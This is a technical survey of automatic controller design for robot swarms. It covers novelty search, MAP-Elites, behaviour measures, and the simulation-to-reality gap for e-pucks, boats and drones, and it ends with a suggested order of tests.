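A 2015 experiment provides good evidence that the modules used by Vanilla and Chocolate were not tailored to particular missions. Five researchers each defined a mission without knowing which design methods were in the study, and both methods produced controllers for all five missions without new modules. The experiment is weak evidence about other kinds of mission, because the researchers had to keep to the e-puck's existing sensors and to an arena with at most three black or white patches, at most five obstacles and possibly a light. The modules respond to floor colour, light, obstacles and neighbours, which is nearly everything such an arena can contain.

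Having to write new modules is less of a drawback if they serve a whole class of missions, because the work is done only once, whereas manual design starts again with every mission.

A more radical approach is to have an optimiser produce the modules as well. Duarte and colleagues evolved neural networks for parts of a task, but a person still divided up the task and arranged the parts. Arlequin evolves neural networks as behaviours and automatically assembles them into a state machine. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* lists tests of it on aggregation and foraging with 20 e-pucks, in simulation and in reality. Nata takes its modules from repertoires of behaviours collected by novelty search. These methods reduce the manual work, but a reader can't tell from the networks' weights what each behaviour does, even though the state machine shows when a robot switches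 behaviour.

The modules' limits are partly intentional. Francesca (2017) argues in a doctoral thesis that neural networks can express too much, which may explain why they transfer badly to real robots, and that a more restricted controller does better. The experiment with two black patches supports this. On real robots, EvoStick's wall-following strategy broke down, and Chocolate and Maple both did significantly better, so at least some of what the modules could not express was of no use outside the simulator. This argument does not apply to missions that require an ability the modules lack altogether, such as sending a message.

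## Searching for many different behaviours

Chocolate and EvoStick each return one controller per mission. With a catalogue of different controllers, a user could pick one that scores slightly less but keeps away from the walls, or switch to another if the first fails on real robots. A catalogue can also reveal unwanted behaviours before they appear in use. The four wheel speeds that Gauci and colleagues found make e-pucks gather, but other values make them scatter or drive in a ring. Whoever is responsible for the swarm should know this before a faulty update installs such values. In *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities*, Brown, Turner and colleagues (2016), working at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, asked more generally which collective behaviours are possible given what each robot can sense, compute and do.

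### Novelty search

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley devised, is an evolutionary algorithm that rewards a controller for making the swarm do something new, whether or not it is useful. Each generation has four steps:

1. Simulate every controller and describe the swarm's behaviour by a few numbers, such as how fast the robots move and how widely they spread.
2. Score each controller by how far its numbers are from those of its nearest neighbours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours.
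3. Add some or all of the new behaviours to the archive.
4. Breed the next generation from the controllers with the highest novelty.

The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Suppose the two numbers are spread and speed, each from 0 to 1, and $k=2$. The archive holds three behaviours, at (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). A new behaviour at (0.1, 0.3) is 0.1 and 0.2 away from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.15. Another at (0.8, 0.9) is 0.5 and 0.99 away, so its novelty is 0.74 and its controller is more likely to be chosen as a parent. Once that behaviour is in the archive, an exact copy has distances of 0 and 0.5 and a novelty of 0.25. The reward for a behaviour falls as similar ones are added to the archive, which pushes the search towards different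 behaviours.

In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes and colleagues compared novelty search with ordinary score-driven evolution. In one task, seven simulated robots that could detect one another only within 25 cm had to gather in an arena three metres square. The researchers ran each method 30 times. Score-driven evolution tended to produce the same strategy, in which the robots drive in large circles, stop when they meet, and leave a cluster after a while if it stays small. Novelty search often found this too, but it also found strategies that use the walls. In one, the robots follow a wall, then curve away through the middle of the arena and form a loose cluster there. Score-driven evolution missed such strategies because robots heading for the walls move apart at first, which lowers their score. The best scores of the two methods were about equal.

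Novelty search avoided the traps in the score in the charging-station task without using the score, but it succeeded because people had put their knowledge of the mission into the description of behaviour. Gomes and colleagues described each behaviour by the share of robots that survived and the average energy of the living ones, which are nearly the same quantities as in the score. With this description, four or five of the five robots survived in the best solutions. When the researchers added the robots' average speed and their distance from the charger, the results became significantly worse. The search found many new combinations of speed and distance, but in almost all of them at most one robot survived.

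### MAP-Elites

Novelty search keeps new behaviours whether or not they are useful. Quality-diversity algorithms instead look for controllers that differ from one another and also perform well. MAP-Elites, a widely used quality-diversity algorithm, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best controller found so far in each cell. It picks a stored controller at random, changes it slightly, simulates the result and works out which cell the new behaviour belongs to. It stores the new controller in that cell if the cell is empty or if the new controller scores higher than the one already there.

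Here is a small imaginary grid for a foraging swarm. The numbers are items delivered.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots close together | 4 | 12 | empty |
| Robots spread out | 7 | 15 | 22 |

If a new controller keeps the robots close together at medium speed and delivers 9 items, the algorithm discards it because the controller already in that cell delivers 12. If another keeps them close together at high speed and delivers only 3, the algorithm keeps it because its cell is empty, and its descendants may improve on it later. The finished grid also shows the user how much a restriction would reduce performance. In this example, a rule against high speed reduces the best result from 22 items to 15.

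To look for hazards, an engineer could measure damage instead of the number of items delivered, and the grid would then hold the worst case found for each type of behaviour. According to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, Meta used MAP-Elites similarly to find adversarial prompts for its language model Llama 3. In swarm robotics, Cazenille and colleagues have used MAP-Elites to evolve robots that assemble into patterns.

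The grid grows quickly with the number of measures. With ten divisions per measure, two measures make 100 cells and five make 100,000. Many searches cannot run enough simulations to fill that many cells.

### What robots with one sensor can do

Brown and colleagues used novelty search to explore swarm behaviours without setting a mission. They simulated 30 robots with the single forward-facing sensor and four-number controller from Gauci's work. The arena was 50 robot diameters wide and had frictionless walls. They described each behaviour with five measures: average speed, scatter, variation in the robots' distances from the swarm's centre, and two measures of rotation around the centre. The search ran for 100 generations and left 8,020 controllers in the archive. To avoid watching them all, the researchers grouped similar behaviours with a clustering algorithm and watched one representative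 of each group.

They recognised six types of behaviour. Researchers already knew two of them: gathering, and cyclic pursuit, in which the robots form an evenly spaced revolving ring. Three were new for robots this simple: dispersal, wall following, and milling, in which the robots chase one another around without settling into a ring. In the sixth, each robot circled by itself and no collective pattern formed. A second clustering algorithm, applied to the same archive, found a narrower range of behaviours, including many rings that differed only in radius and speed.

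*Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) presents a later version of the search that adapts to a user's preferences, although the user need not know beforehand which behaviours are interesting or even possible. In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) studied swarms whose robots are not all alike and found that the earlier methods missed behaviours in these swarms.

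These searches all took place in simulation. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, deployed the results on eight real robots, which cost about $80 each and had one forward-facing sensor. They call their procedure Real2Sim2Real because they first measure the robots, then build the simulator from those measurements, and finally return to the robots. For example, the robots could drive at 20 cm per second but sensed one another reliably only at speeds up to 9 cm per second, so the researchers limited the simulated robots to that speed. They adjusted the simulator's friction until its collisions looked like real ones. Where changing the robots was easier than changing the simulator, they added bump shields and a better distance sensor.

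They also replaced the five hand-made measures with a learned description. They recorded 6,000 simulated videos of random controllers and trained a neural network to summarise each video as 512 numbers. The training needed no behaviour labels, because it only taught the network to produce similar numbers for two copies of the same video, cropped and rotated differently, and different numbers for other videos. Each novelty search then collected 5,000 controllers, from which a clustering algorithm chose ten representatives.

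The three searches with the learned description found an average of 2.6 recognisable behaviour types, compared with 1.6 for three searches with the hand-made measures. Only the searches with the learned description found dispersal. Of the 60 representatives from both sets of searches, 30 showed a recognisable collective behaviour. On the real robots, 20 of those 30 worked at the first attempt and 27 within three, with no change to the controller. When the researchers repeated the search without most of their measurements, only 4 of 18 worked at the first attempt and 5 within three. The first-attempt figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to use a behaviour, but a behaviour that appears even once in three attempts is a problem for someone looking for hazards.

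The search in the uncorrected simulator also found wall-following and milling, which never worked on the real robots. Real robots rub against a wall instead of sliding along it, and milling robots collide head-on and jam. Mattson and colleagues conclude that both behaviours came from faults in the simulator and that these robots cannot perform them. Both behaviours were among the three reported as new from the 2016 search, which used an arena with frictionless walls. Novelty search cannot distinguish simulator faults from discoveries, and it may well favour behaviours that depend on such faults, since unrealistic physics allows unusual behaviour.

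### Robots that learn to predict their own sensors

Kaiser and Hamann reach variety by another route in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*. Each robot has two neural networks. One controls its movements, and the other predicts what its sensors will read at the next step. Evolution sets the weights of both, and the only score is how accurate the predictions are:

$$F=\frac{1}{TNR}\sum_{t}\sum_{n}\sum_{r}\bigl(1-|p^n_r(t)-s^n_r(t)|\bigr),$$

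where $p$ is the prediction and $s$ the actual reading, for $R$ sensors on each of $N$ robots over $T$ steps. If a robot has 14 on/off sensors and predicts 12 of them correctly at every step, it scores 12/14, or 0.86. Robots can raise this score by predicting better or by behaving so that their surroundings become easier to predict. Other robots make up most of those surroundings, so the swarm often arranges itself into a stable pattern.

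In the main experiments, 100 simulated robots moved on a square grid. Kaiser and Hamann defined nine patterns, including lines, pairs, clusters and swirls, and ran evolution 50 times for each grid size. On a 16 by 16 grid, the runs produced seven of the nine. On the most crowded grid the robots could only bunch together, and on sparse grids they mostly formed pairs or lines or spread out at random. Noise reduced the variety of patterns. When 15% of sensor readings were wrong on a 20 by 20 grid, all 20 runs ended in random dispersion, which doesn't depend on exact positions.

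Novelty search produced a wider range of patterns on the same grids, but with a typical controller, fewer robots joined the pattern. When the researchers selected the 50 controllers whose patterns included the most robots, most of those controllers made the robots bunch together. The researchers note that picking the best controller for each pattern from novelty search's results would beat their own method in variety and quality, and they suggest using MAP-Elites to avoid this extra selection step.

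The user can steer the method by fixing some predictions in advance. On the 20 by 20 grid, lines emerged in 25% of runs. This rose to 90% when four of the 14 predictions were fixed so that robots always expected neighbours in front and behind, and to 100% when all 14 were fixed. With all 14 fixed, the predictions work as an objective function that a designer can write from the viewpoint of a single robot.

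A swarm whose robots make accurate predictions is not necessarily useful or easy for a person to predict. In a realistic simulator, with four robots among small wooden boxes, some swarms drove backwards until the safety layer stopped them at the edge of the arena. Their sensor readings then hardly changed, so their predictions were nearly perfect. Kaiser and Hamann also evolved controllers directly on four real robots. This avoids the transfer from simulation, but battery life limited each run to 350 ten-second trials, compared with 5,000 controllers per run in the grid experiments.

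### Nata and its repertoire of modules

A catalogue can also supply parts for other controllers. Chocolate relies on hand-written modules. Nata, an AutoMoDe method introduced by Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari (2023), instead uses a quality-diversity algorithm to build a repertoire of neural networks that behave differently from one another. It does this once, before anyone specifies a mission. Nata also generates the conditions for switching between behaviours automatically, from a list of what the robot can sense. For each mission, an optimiser then assembles a probabilistic finite-state machine from the networks and conditions.

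The researchers tested Nata on three missions in simulation and on real robots. Their online supplement, Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari (2022), *Automatic modular design of robot swarms based on repertoires of behaviors*, provides the scores and controllers for Nata, Arlequin, Chocolate and EvoStick. In a doctoral thesis, Hasselmann (2023) asks whether an automatic method can be as robust as one with hand-written modules and as versatile as neuroevolution. Hasselmann concludes that Nata and Arlequin outperformed the neuroevolutionary method and crossed the reality gap "relatively better than neuroevolutionary methods". So Nata kept at least part of the robustness of modular design. However, the comparison is with networks evolved for a whole mission, so it does not establish that Nata's modules transfer as well as Chocolate's.

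One reason to expect some loss is that a search for variety can collect behaviours that exist only because of faults in the simulator, like the robots' wall-following, and every later mission can then use those faulty modules. But because the repertoire is made only once, engineers could test each network on real robots and remove those that fail. With EvoStick, they would have to repeat such tests for every new mission.

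### When opposite behaviours get similar numbers

All these catalogues depend on how the designer measures behaviour, and simple measures can miss large differences. Suppose 20 robots stand evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 m, and another 20 stand in two tight clusters 2 m apart. In both swarms the robots are on average 1 m from the centre, so a search that records only this distance will treat them as the same. Counting clusters would distinguish these two swarms, but not a swarm with two clusters 1 m apart from one with two clusters 3 m apart.

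Gomes and colleagues call this conflation, and in their aggregation task it changed what the search found. When they recorded distances from the centre, novelty search produced more strategies that used the walls. When they recorded the number of clusters, it produced robots that followed one another in a line. Gomes and Christensen, in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, proposed two general measures based on the robots' sensor readings and movements, so that designers would not need new ones for every task.

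In *How Swarms Differ*, Jesus and Kuckling (February 2026) tested how well such measures work outside the tasks they were invented for. They simulated six behaviours: two kinds of flocking, aggregation, dispersion and two kinds of random walk. They described each behaviour with four sets of measures from earlier papers, and compared the descriptions using four similarity formulas, including the two from Gomes and Christensen. With one combination of measures and formula, in which identical behaviours score 1, aggregation and dispersion scored 0.86 and the two kinds of flocking scored 0.83, so two opposite behaviours were rated more alike than two versions of the same one. If a novelty search using this combination had already found a swarm that gathers, it would rate one that scatters as barely new.

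The same measures did much better with another formula, which counts how often robots are in each possible state, and clearly separated flocking from aggregation. But when that formula was applied to the robots' positions and velocities, aggregation and dispersion again scored as more alike than the two kinds of flocking. Jesus and Kuckling conclude that the choice of formula affects the result at least as much as the behaviours do.

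They also trained a classifier to name the behaviour from each set of measures. The best version was right 49% of the time on new examples, compared with about 17% for guessing. Each example covered only half a second, which may be too short to distinguish a slowly gathering swarm from one moving at random. The simulated robots were also points that could not collide.

Learned descriptions reduce the problem but do not remove it. Mattson and colleagues tested theirs on 500 labelled videos by comparing each video with one of the same behaviour and one of a different behaviour. For the three collective behaviours, the learned description placed the video of the different behaviour closer in 25% to 30% of comparisons, compared with 25% to 46% for the hand-made measures.

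An engineer looking for hazards should therefore start by listing what the swarm must not do and include a measure for each item. If drones must stay inside an area, one measure should be the greatest distance any of them travels beyond the boundary. Average speed and scatter will not reveal a violation, because a compact swarm flying at normal speed has the same values on either side of the boundary.

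### Behaviours missing from a catalogue

A behaviour that a search finds is possible, at least in the simulator used, but one that it misses may still be possible too. For example, the 2016 search found dispersal with the five hand-made measures, but all three 2025 searches with those measures missed it. Searching with the learned description found it in the same 2025 simulator, and the real robots then performed it. Someone who relied only on the hand-made measures in 2025 could have wrongly concluded that these robots would never disperse.

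Rare behaviours are easy to miss even with good measures. If one controller in 10,000 produces a certain behaviour, a random sample of 5,000 controllers has a 61% chance of missing it. Novelty search can do better because it targets unexplored regions, but only if the measures distinguish the behaviour from others. Searching also gets harder with more parameters, since several thousand controllers can cover the settings of four parameters fairly densely, but not those of 50.

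These catalogues compare many controllers, but an official approving a swarm usually has to judge only one. To find out what that controller might do in unusual circumstances, an engineer could keep it fixed and let the algorithm vary the starting positions, the number of robots or the sensor faults. Such a search might find a dangerous case that hundreds of random tests would miss, but only a proof could establish that no such case exists.

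## Moving a controller from simulation to real robots

Almost all the controllers described so far came from a simulator, where they usually scored well. How much their scores drop on real robots depends heavily on the design method. For neural networks, the main evidence is the 2021 comparison by Hasselmann and colleagues.

### Nine ways to evolve a network, tested on e-pucks

The comparison covered nine set-ups of the methods introduced earlier: EvoStick, two versions each of CMA-ES and xNES, and four of NEAT. The NEAT versions differed in whether the search began with a fully wired or an unconnected network and whether the network could form loops. Chocolate and the random walk were the baselines. Chocolate and each of the nine set-ups designed ten controllers for each of five missions: homing, shelter, foraging, the directional gate, and gathering on one of two black patches. This produced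 450 neural networks and 50 state machines, the latter all from Chocolate. The simulator added noise to sensors and wheels and varied the starting positions, and the team discarded no runs with the 20 real e-pucks.

In simulation, the networks scored about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better, and all nine methods clearly beat the random walk. On the robots, all nine did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The differences between the nine also disappeared, so picking the best one in simulation would not have helped. Chocolate's score dropped too, but much less.

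Real robots bunched together more than simulated ones, mostly against the walls. Simulated robots slide off walls and off one another, whereas real e-pucks tend to get stuck, and Hasselmann and colleagues suspect that the simulator models friction too crudely. Many of the orderly circles that robots traced in the simulator also became squashed and irregular on the real floor, probably because sensors and motors vary slightly between e-pucks. Crowding worsened both the bunching and the distortion of the paths.

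A small mismatch between a robot's wheels can substantially change the circle it drives. If a robot with wheels 5 cm apart should drive a circle with a radius of 50 cm, but its outer wheel runs 2% slow, the radius grows to about 63 cm. In an arena 2.5 m across, that could easily take the robot past the food instead of over it, and a network without memory cannot detect that the robot has missed. The irregular paths were most noticeable in foraging and at the gate.

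### The overfitting explanation

IRIDIA's researchers explain these results with an idea from machine learning, the bias-variance tradeoff. Imagine training a model many times, each time on a different set of examples. Bias is how far its average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how much its predictions scatter from one training to the next. For squared errors,

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise},$$

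where the noise is the part that no model could predict. A very simple model has high bias because it cannot represent the truth, and a very flexible one has high variance because it picks up accidents of its particular examples. The error on new examples is therefore lowest at some intermediate level of flexibility.

Training length has a similar effect. As training continues, the error on the training examples keeps falling, but the error on new examples falls at first and later rises, which is called overfitting.

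In *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) liken the simulator to training examples and the real world to new ones. If this is right, then beyond some point, using a more flexible type of controller or a longer search should improve performance in simulation but worsen it on real robots.

Chocolate's results fit the prediction that more flexible controllers lose more performance on real robots, since its small set of behaviours gives the optimiser few ways to exploit a quirk of the simulator. The 2021 comparison fits less well, because it found no greater loss for networks with a hidden layer than for the less flexible networks without one. All the networks may already have performed so close to the random walk that they had little performance left to lose.

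People also wrote Chocolate's modules specifically for the e-puck. Some of its robustness may come from their knowledge of the real robot. If so, an equally tight restriction chosen by someone who didn't know the e-puck would help less. Arlequin, which uses evolved neural networks instead of these modules, still crossed the reality gap somewhat better than ordinary neuroevolution, so the restriction probably explains some of the robustness.

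The analogy also has a weakness. In machine learning, training and test examples normally come from the same source and differ only by chance, but a simulator with overly slippery walls is wrong in the same way in every run. A controller that relies on that slipperiness will fail on real robots even if the search was short.

### Overdesign and early stopping

Birattari and colleagues tested the prediction about longer searches. They ran EvoStick 30 times for 256 generations and saved the best network after generations 4, 16, 64 and 256. They tested each of the 120 networks once in simulation and once on 20 e-pucks. The robots had 240 seconds to gather on one of two black patches, and the score was the share of robots on the fuller patch at the end.

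Between generations 64 and 256, which took an extra 192,000 simulations, the average score rose in simulation but fell on the robots. Both changes were statistically significant. The researchers call this overdesign. In the 2021 comparison, EvoStick ran for about 200 generations, so its networks may well have performed worse on the robots than networks from earlier generations would have.

The obvious remedy is early stopping, which means ending the search before performance on real robots starts to fall. The right moment to stop may differ between missions, and it is hard to identify because the simulated score is still rising. A user could test intermediate controllers on a second simulator or on real robots, though tests on real robots take time and give up some of the convenience of automatic design. Birattari and colleagues warn that they studied one method and one task, and that establishing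 overdesign as a fact would require studying many more of both. Hasselmann and colleagues nevertheless consider such restraints on the search, known as regularisation, the most promising direction for neural networks in swarms.

### Is the simulator to blame?

Hasselmann and colleagues cite the random walk, which performed about the same in simulation and in reality, as evidence that the simulator is reasonably faithful. This evidence is limited because a randomly walking robot uses only its proximity sensors and wheels, and it turns away from obstacles instead of pushing against them. The comparison therefore doesn't test the light sensors or the range-and-bearing board, and it tests friction only slightly. Chocolate's performance is better evidence because it shows that the simulator was good enough to design working controllers for all five missions.

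Ligot and Birattari tested the engineer's answer with a second version of the simulator, which predicted real scores more accurately than the usual one. If poor realism causes the losses, designing controllers in the second version should reduce them. For each of two missions (foraging, and gathering on one of two patches), they ran Chocolate and EvoStick ten times each in both versions, which produced 80 controllers. They then tried each controller once on 20 e-pucks. The table gives the average loss as a share of the controller's score in the simulator version where it was designed.

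| Method | Designed in | Average loss on real robots | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | usual simulator | 29% | 20% to 38% |
| Chocolate | second version | 25% | 13% to 37% |
| EvoStick | usual simulator | 81% | 74% to 88% |
| EvoStick | second version | 86% | 80% to 92% |

Changing the method made a very large difference, with Chocolate keeping roughly three quarters of its score and EvoStick less than a fifth. The choice of simulator had no clear effect.

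However, the two versions differ only in noise, and walls, friction and collisions work the same way in both. The second has three times as much noise on the wheels and 18 times as much on the light sensors, and its robots fail to locate a neighbour 90% of the time instead of 85%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the usual noise settings were not the problem, but it doesn't show whether a better model of friction would have prevented EvoStick's failure. Hasselmann and colleagues suspect that friction caused the clustering.

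A controller can also fail without reality being more complex than the simulator. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari moved controllers from one simulator to another that was no more complex, and the scores still dropped. A difference between the simulators was enough to lower the scores, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

Hasselmann and colleagues are reluctant to repair a simulator after controllers fail in it, because the repair may suit only the missions and methods that exposed the fault, and because it adds human intervention to a process that should be automatic. This rule is sensible for comparing automatic methods, but a team with one robot and one mission has no reason to follow it and should correct the friction in its simulator.

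Researchers working with single robots have proposed other remedies. In Jakobi's minimal simulations, the designer models only the few features that the behaviour needs and adds heavy noise to everything else, so that the controller cannot rely on it. Koos and colleagues tested some candidate controllers on a real robot during the search and used the results to estimate which others would transfer. Lehman and colleagues rewarded controllers for reacting strongly to changes in their sensor readings, and these transferred better. As of 2021, Hasselmann and colleagues knew of no swarm study that had applied most of the proposed remedies.

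### Evolved networks on open water

Evolved networks have worked on real swarms. Quinn's three robots are an early case, and Birattari and colleagues list several others from the following years, all with two to four robots. In the most impressive case, Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015) built ten boats and tested them outdoors in a basin connected to the Tagus river in Lisbon (*Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*). Each boat was 60 cm long and cost about €300. The wind blew at 15 to 40 km/h, and the boats drifted at about 0.2 m/s, twice as fast as in the simulator.

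The simulator was crude. It was two-dimensional and contained no fluid dynamics, only a motion model fitted to measurements of one boat. NEAT evolved the networks in ten runs for each of four tasks, and the team tested some of the best on the water, mostly with eight boats:

- In homing, the boats had to visit waypoints 40 m apart. All three controllers tested did so without collisions and performed much as they had in simulation.
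- In dispersion, each boat had to keep 20 m from its nearest neighbour. All three controllers missed this distance by about 1 m in simulation. On the water, one missed it by 2 m and the other two did considerably worse.
- In clustering, one controller did better than in simulation, one did worse and one about the same. The results varied a lot with the starting positions, in simulation as well.
- In monitoring, the boats had to keep revisiting an area of 10,000 square metres. They did better than in simulation, because some real boats were faster than the simulated ones.

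Dispersion failed on the real boats. The simulated boats held their positions by circling slowly, but the real boats made larger circles and so drifted away. As with the e-pucks, a strategy based on precise circles transferred badly. The three dispersion controllers also scored equally well in simulation, so those scores could not be used to choose among them.

The swarm performed well despite problems missing from the simulation. Motors sometimes cut out, and GPS readings were often wrong. During monitoring, the fastest boat was at times 0.6 m/s faster than the slowest, compared with 0.1 m/s in simulation. When the team removed four of the eight boats partway through and later added two, coverage fell and rose roughly with the number of boats.

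### Why the boats did better than the e-pucks

Noise in simulation partly explains how well a controller transfers to real robots. Duarte and colleagues varied the boats' properties from trial to trial, added errors to sensors and motors at every step, and simulated currents. Each trial also used five to ten boats in new starting positions. But the e-puck simulations also included noise and random starts, so noise cannot be the full explanation.

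Space probably matters more. Eight boats monitoring 10,000 square metres have 1,250 square metres each, a square about 59 boat lengths across. Each e-puck had a square about seven robot widths across, with walls around the arena. The boats rarely had a chance to touch anything, so it hardly mattered that their simulator was poor at collisions. The scoring formula pushed them further apart. It multiplied the whole score by

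$$S = 0.1 + 0.9\cdot\frac{\min(3,\, d_{\min})}{3},$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance in metres between any two boats during the trial. If two boats came within 1.5 m of each other even once, the swarm lost 45% of its score. Duarte and colleagues wanted to protect the boats, but the penalty also kept the search away from situations that the simulator got wrong.

The networks also had easier inputs than those of an e-puck, which has to rely on infrared readings that differ from robot to robot. Each boat broadcast its GPS position once a second, and software turned the positions into distances to the nearest neighbour in each of four directions. The same software ran in the simulator.

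The boats also benefited from tailoring and selection. People wrote a scoring formula for each task, with distances that suited these boats, and gave them sensors for waypoints and for the boundary of the area. The team then tested only the three best of ten controllers on the water, and only one for monitoring, whereas Hasselmann and colleagues tested all ten. The team also didn't test a random walk or a modular controller on the water for comparison. The boats show that evolved networks can work outdoors, but they are much weaker evidence that running NEAT once on a new mission will produce a working controller.

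### Drones trained by reinforcement learning

In June 2025, Kegeleirs and Birattari still complained of a "scarcity of convincing experiments" with real swarms trained by reinforcement learning, but this is no longer true for drones.

*Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that combines networks trained separately for different kinds of mission. The controller flew on two types of drone without retraining. Eight 29-gram Crazyflie drones passed through a series of narrow gates without colliding. In a race through five rings they reached 2 m/s, but the gaps between them shrank to almost 5 cm, the distance that counted as a collision. Sixteen drones formed a sequence of letters. In an exploration task, eight drones covered 97.7% of the area, and when half of them dropped out partway through, the rest still reached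 91.1%. The controller also flew outdoors in woodland without GPS.

These drones usually kept about half a metre apart, only five or six times their own width, so their swarm was at least as dense as the e-pucks'. Like the boats, they were trained to stay clear of one another, and they never had to push along a wall. Avoiding contact may therefore matter more for transfer than keeping the swarm sparse.

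*Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports outdoor flights in which a team of drones surrounded a moving target among obstacles without colliding. The drones did all their computing on board, but when the target was in view, they took its position from shared location estimates instead of detecting it themselves. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), two drones carried a hanging load and held position to within about 8 cm in wind, compared with 6 cm in still air. A motion-capture system gave each drone the positions of the load and the other drone. Shared location estimates and motion capture both remove some of the sensor errors that a swarm would face in the field.

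Like the boats' controllers, these relied heavily on human preparation. Zhou and colleagues built their rewards from hand-chosen terms for keeping together, keeping apart and matching speed, and used a separate planner to direct the drones on longer missions. They also expressed all distances as multiples of a reference spacing so that a network trained at one scale could control drones at another. For a single drone, *E2E-Fly* (2026) attributes successful transfer to combining a simulator fitted to the real drone, compensation for delays, variation in the simulated physics, and added noise.

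The 2021 results cover only general-purpose methods, given no mission-specific help, on robots that constantly bump into things, so they do not show that neural networks cannot control real swarms. The drone flights do not establish that learned controllers transfer better than modular ones, because Zhou and colleagues' success rates of 96% to 100% and their comparison with five other controllers come from simulation, where learned controllers have the advantage of familiar conditions. There is still little evidence from ground robots. Zhao and colleagues' robot cars, mentioned earlier, are one of the few examples.

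### From one type of robot to another

Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023) studied the deployment gap between two types of robot, the e-puck and the Mercator. The Mercator is about three times as large and three times as fast as the e-puck, but the two have equivalent sensors, and the researchers scaled the arena to match. For each of three missions, Chocolate and EvoStick each designed ten controllers per robot type, 120 in all. The team tested every controller on both robot types, in swarms of three.

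Controllers from both methods did worse on the robot type they were not designed for, and the performance of EvoStick's controllers dropped significantly more. In simulation, this produced a rank inversion, with EvoStick's controllers better on the intended robot and Chocolate's better after the switch.

Running the design method again for the new robot worked better than transferring the finished controller. Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in the journal version, *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*. The researchers were surprised that EvoStick performed better on real Mercators than on real e-pucks, the robots it was developed for. How much performance a method loses in reality therefore also depends on the robot, and a figure such as EvoStick's 81% may not apply to other machines.

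This was an easy case, because the two robots had the same proportions of speed, size and sensor range. Two drones from different manufacturers will seldom match so well. A buyer who replaces the airframe should plan to redesign the controller and repeat the tests, including any that supported a safety approval. Kegeleirs and Birattari suggest that if controllers do transfer between a small, cheap robot and the intended one, engineers can save money by using the small one for tests with large swarms.

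### Simulators that are crude on purpose

Detailed simulators are slow and need updating whenever the robots change. In *Simulate Less, Expect More*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue for simple simulators whose conditions are harder for the robots than those in reality. They reason that a behaviour that appears in such a simulator should also appear on the real robots.

Researchers tried to make two-wheeled robots called Flockbots chase one another in a circle. They measured the speed and turning rate of five robots and how reliably the infrared sensor detected another robot. They then gave the simulated robots a smaller detection area and made them differ more from one another. They simulated many combinations of speed and turning rate and mapped which ones produced a circle. Nine real robots, set to the middle of that region of the map, formed a circle on the first full attempt. Of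 nine experiments with different settings, five matched the map, and in the other four the real robots formed a circle more easily than the map predicted.

The method had also saved effort by ruling out two other types of robot early, one of them a kind of small airship. Even in simulation, these robots never formed a circle.

Adding noise to a simulator does not always make a task harder. Real e-pucks escape the deadlocks of Gauci's aggregation controller because they bump and slip, so a noisy simulator can hide a failure that more precise robots would suffer. The map also errs towards underpredicting a behaviour, which is the safer error when the behaviour is wanted but makes the map unsuitable for ruling out an unwanted one. If the circle had been a hazard, four of the nine experiments would have been more dangerous than predicted.

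The number of adjustable parameters may explain why this approach succeeded, while Ligot and Birattari found that designing in a noisier simulator did not help EvoStick. Vega and colleagues fixed the rule by hand and varied only two numbers, which left very little to overfit. EvoStick sets 50 weights and could apparently still exploit many of the simulator's quirks despite the extra noise.

Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, train drone controllers in a very simple simulator, which treats each drone as a point, and add a learned correction based on flights of a single drone in a detailed simulator. On four tasks with 3 to 18 drones, their controllers beat those trained without the correction in all 24 combinations, and those trained from scratch in the detailed simulator in 22. All the tests were in simulation. The correction also leaves out the air that one drone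 pushes down onto another, because it is based on drones flying alone.

### An order of tests

The cheapest tests should come first, so that expensive runs with a full swarm are left for controllers that have a chance.

1. Measure the real robots, and measure several of them. Duarte and colleagues based their motion model on one boat, and the differences within their fleet turned out to be up to six times larger than in the simulator.
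2. Run a few trivial behaviours in simulation and on the robots before designing anything. A random walk is a good start. Add one test for each sensor, and one in which a robot drives into a wall and another in which it drives into a second robot. Repair the simulator now, while no controller can influence the repairs.
3. Design several controllers and save some from earlier in each search. Simulate them all again from new starting positions, and watch for strategies that depend on precise circles or on sliding along walls.
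4. Try the survivors in a second simulator. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) gives an example with a single drone. The average of its deepest intrusions into an obstacle's safety zone rose from 0.1 mm in the first simulator to 18.8 mm in the second, and the worst was 97 mm. The researchers suggest enlarging the obstacles during training by a matching margin.
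5. Put the controller on one robot, then on two or three, then on the full number at the density of the real mission. Compare the paths with the simulated ones as well as the scores. Small groups can look fine, because clustering and irregular paths get worse in a crowd.
6. Run the full swarm many times from random starts, keep every run, and include a random walk and a simpler controller for comparison. Ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 26%, and 30 such runs with a rate of about 10%.
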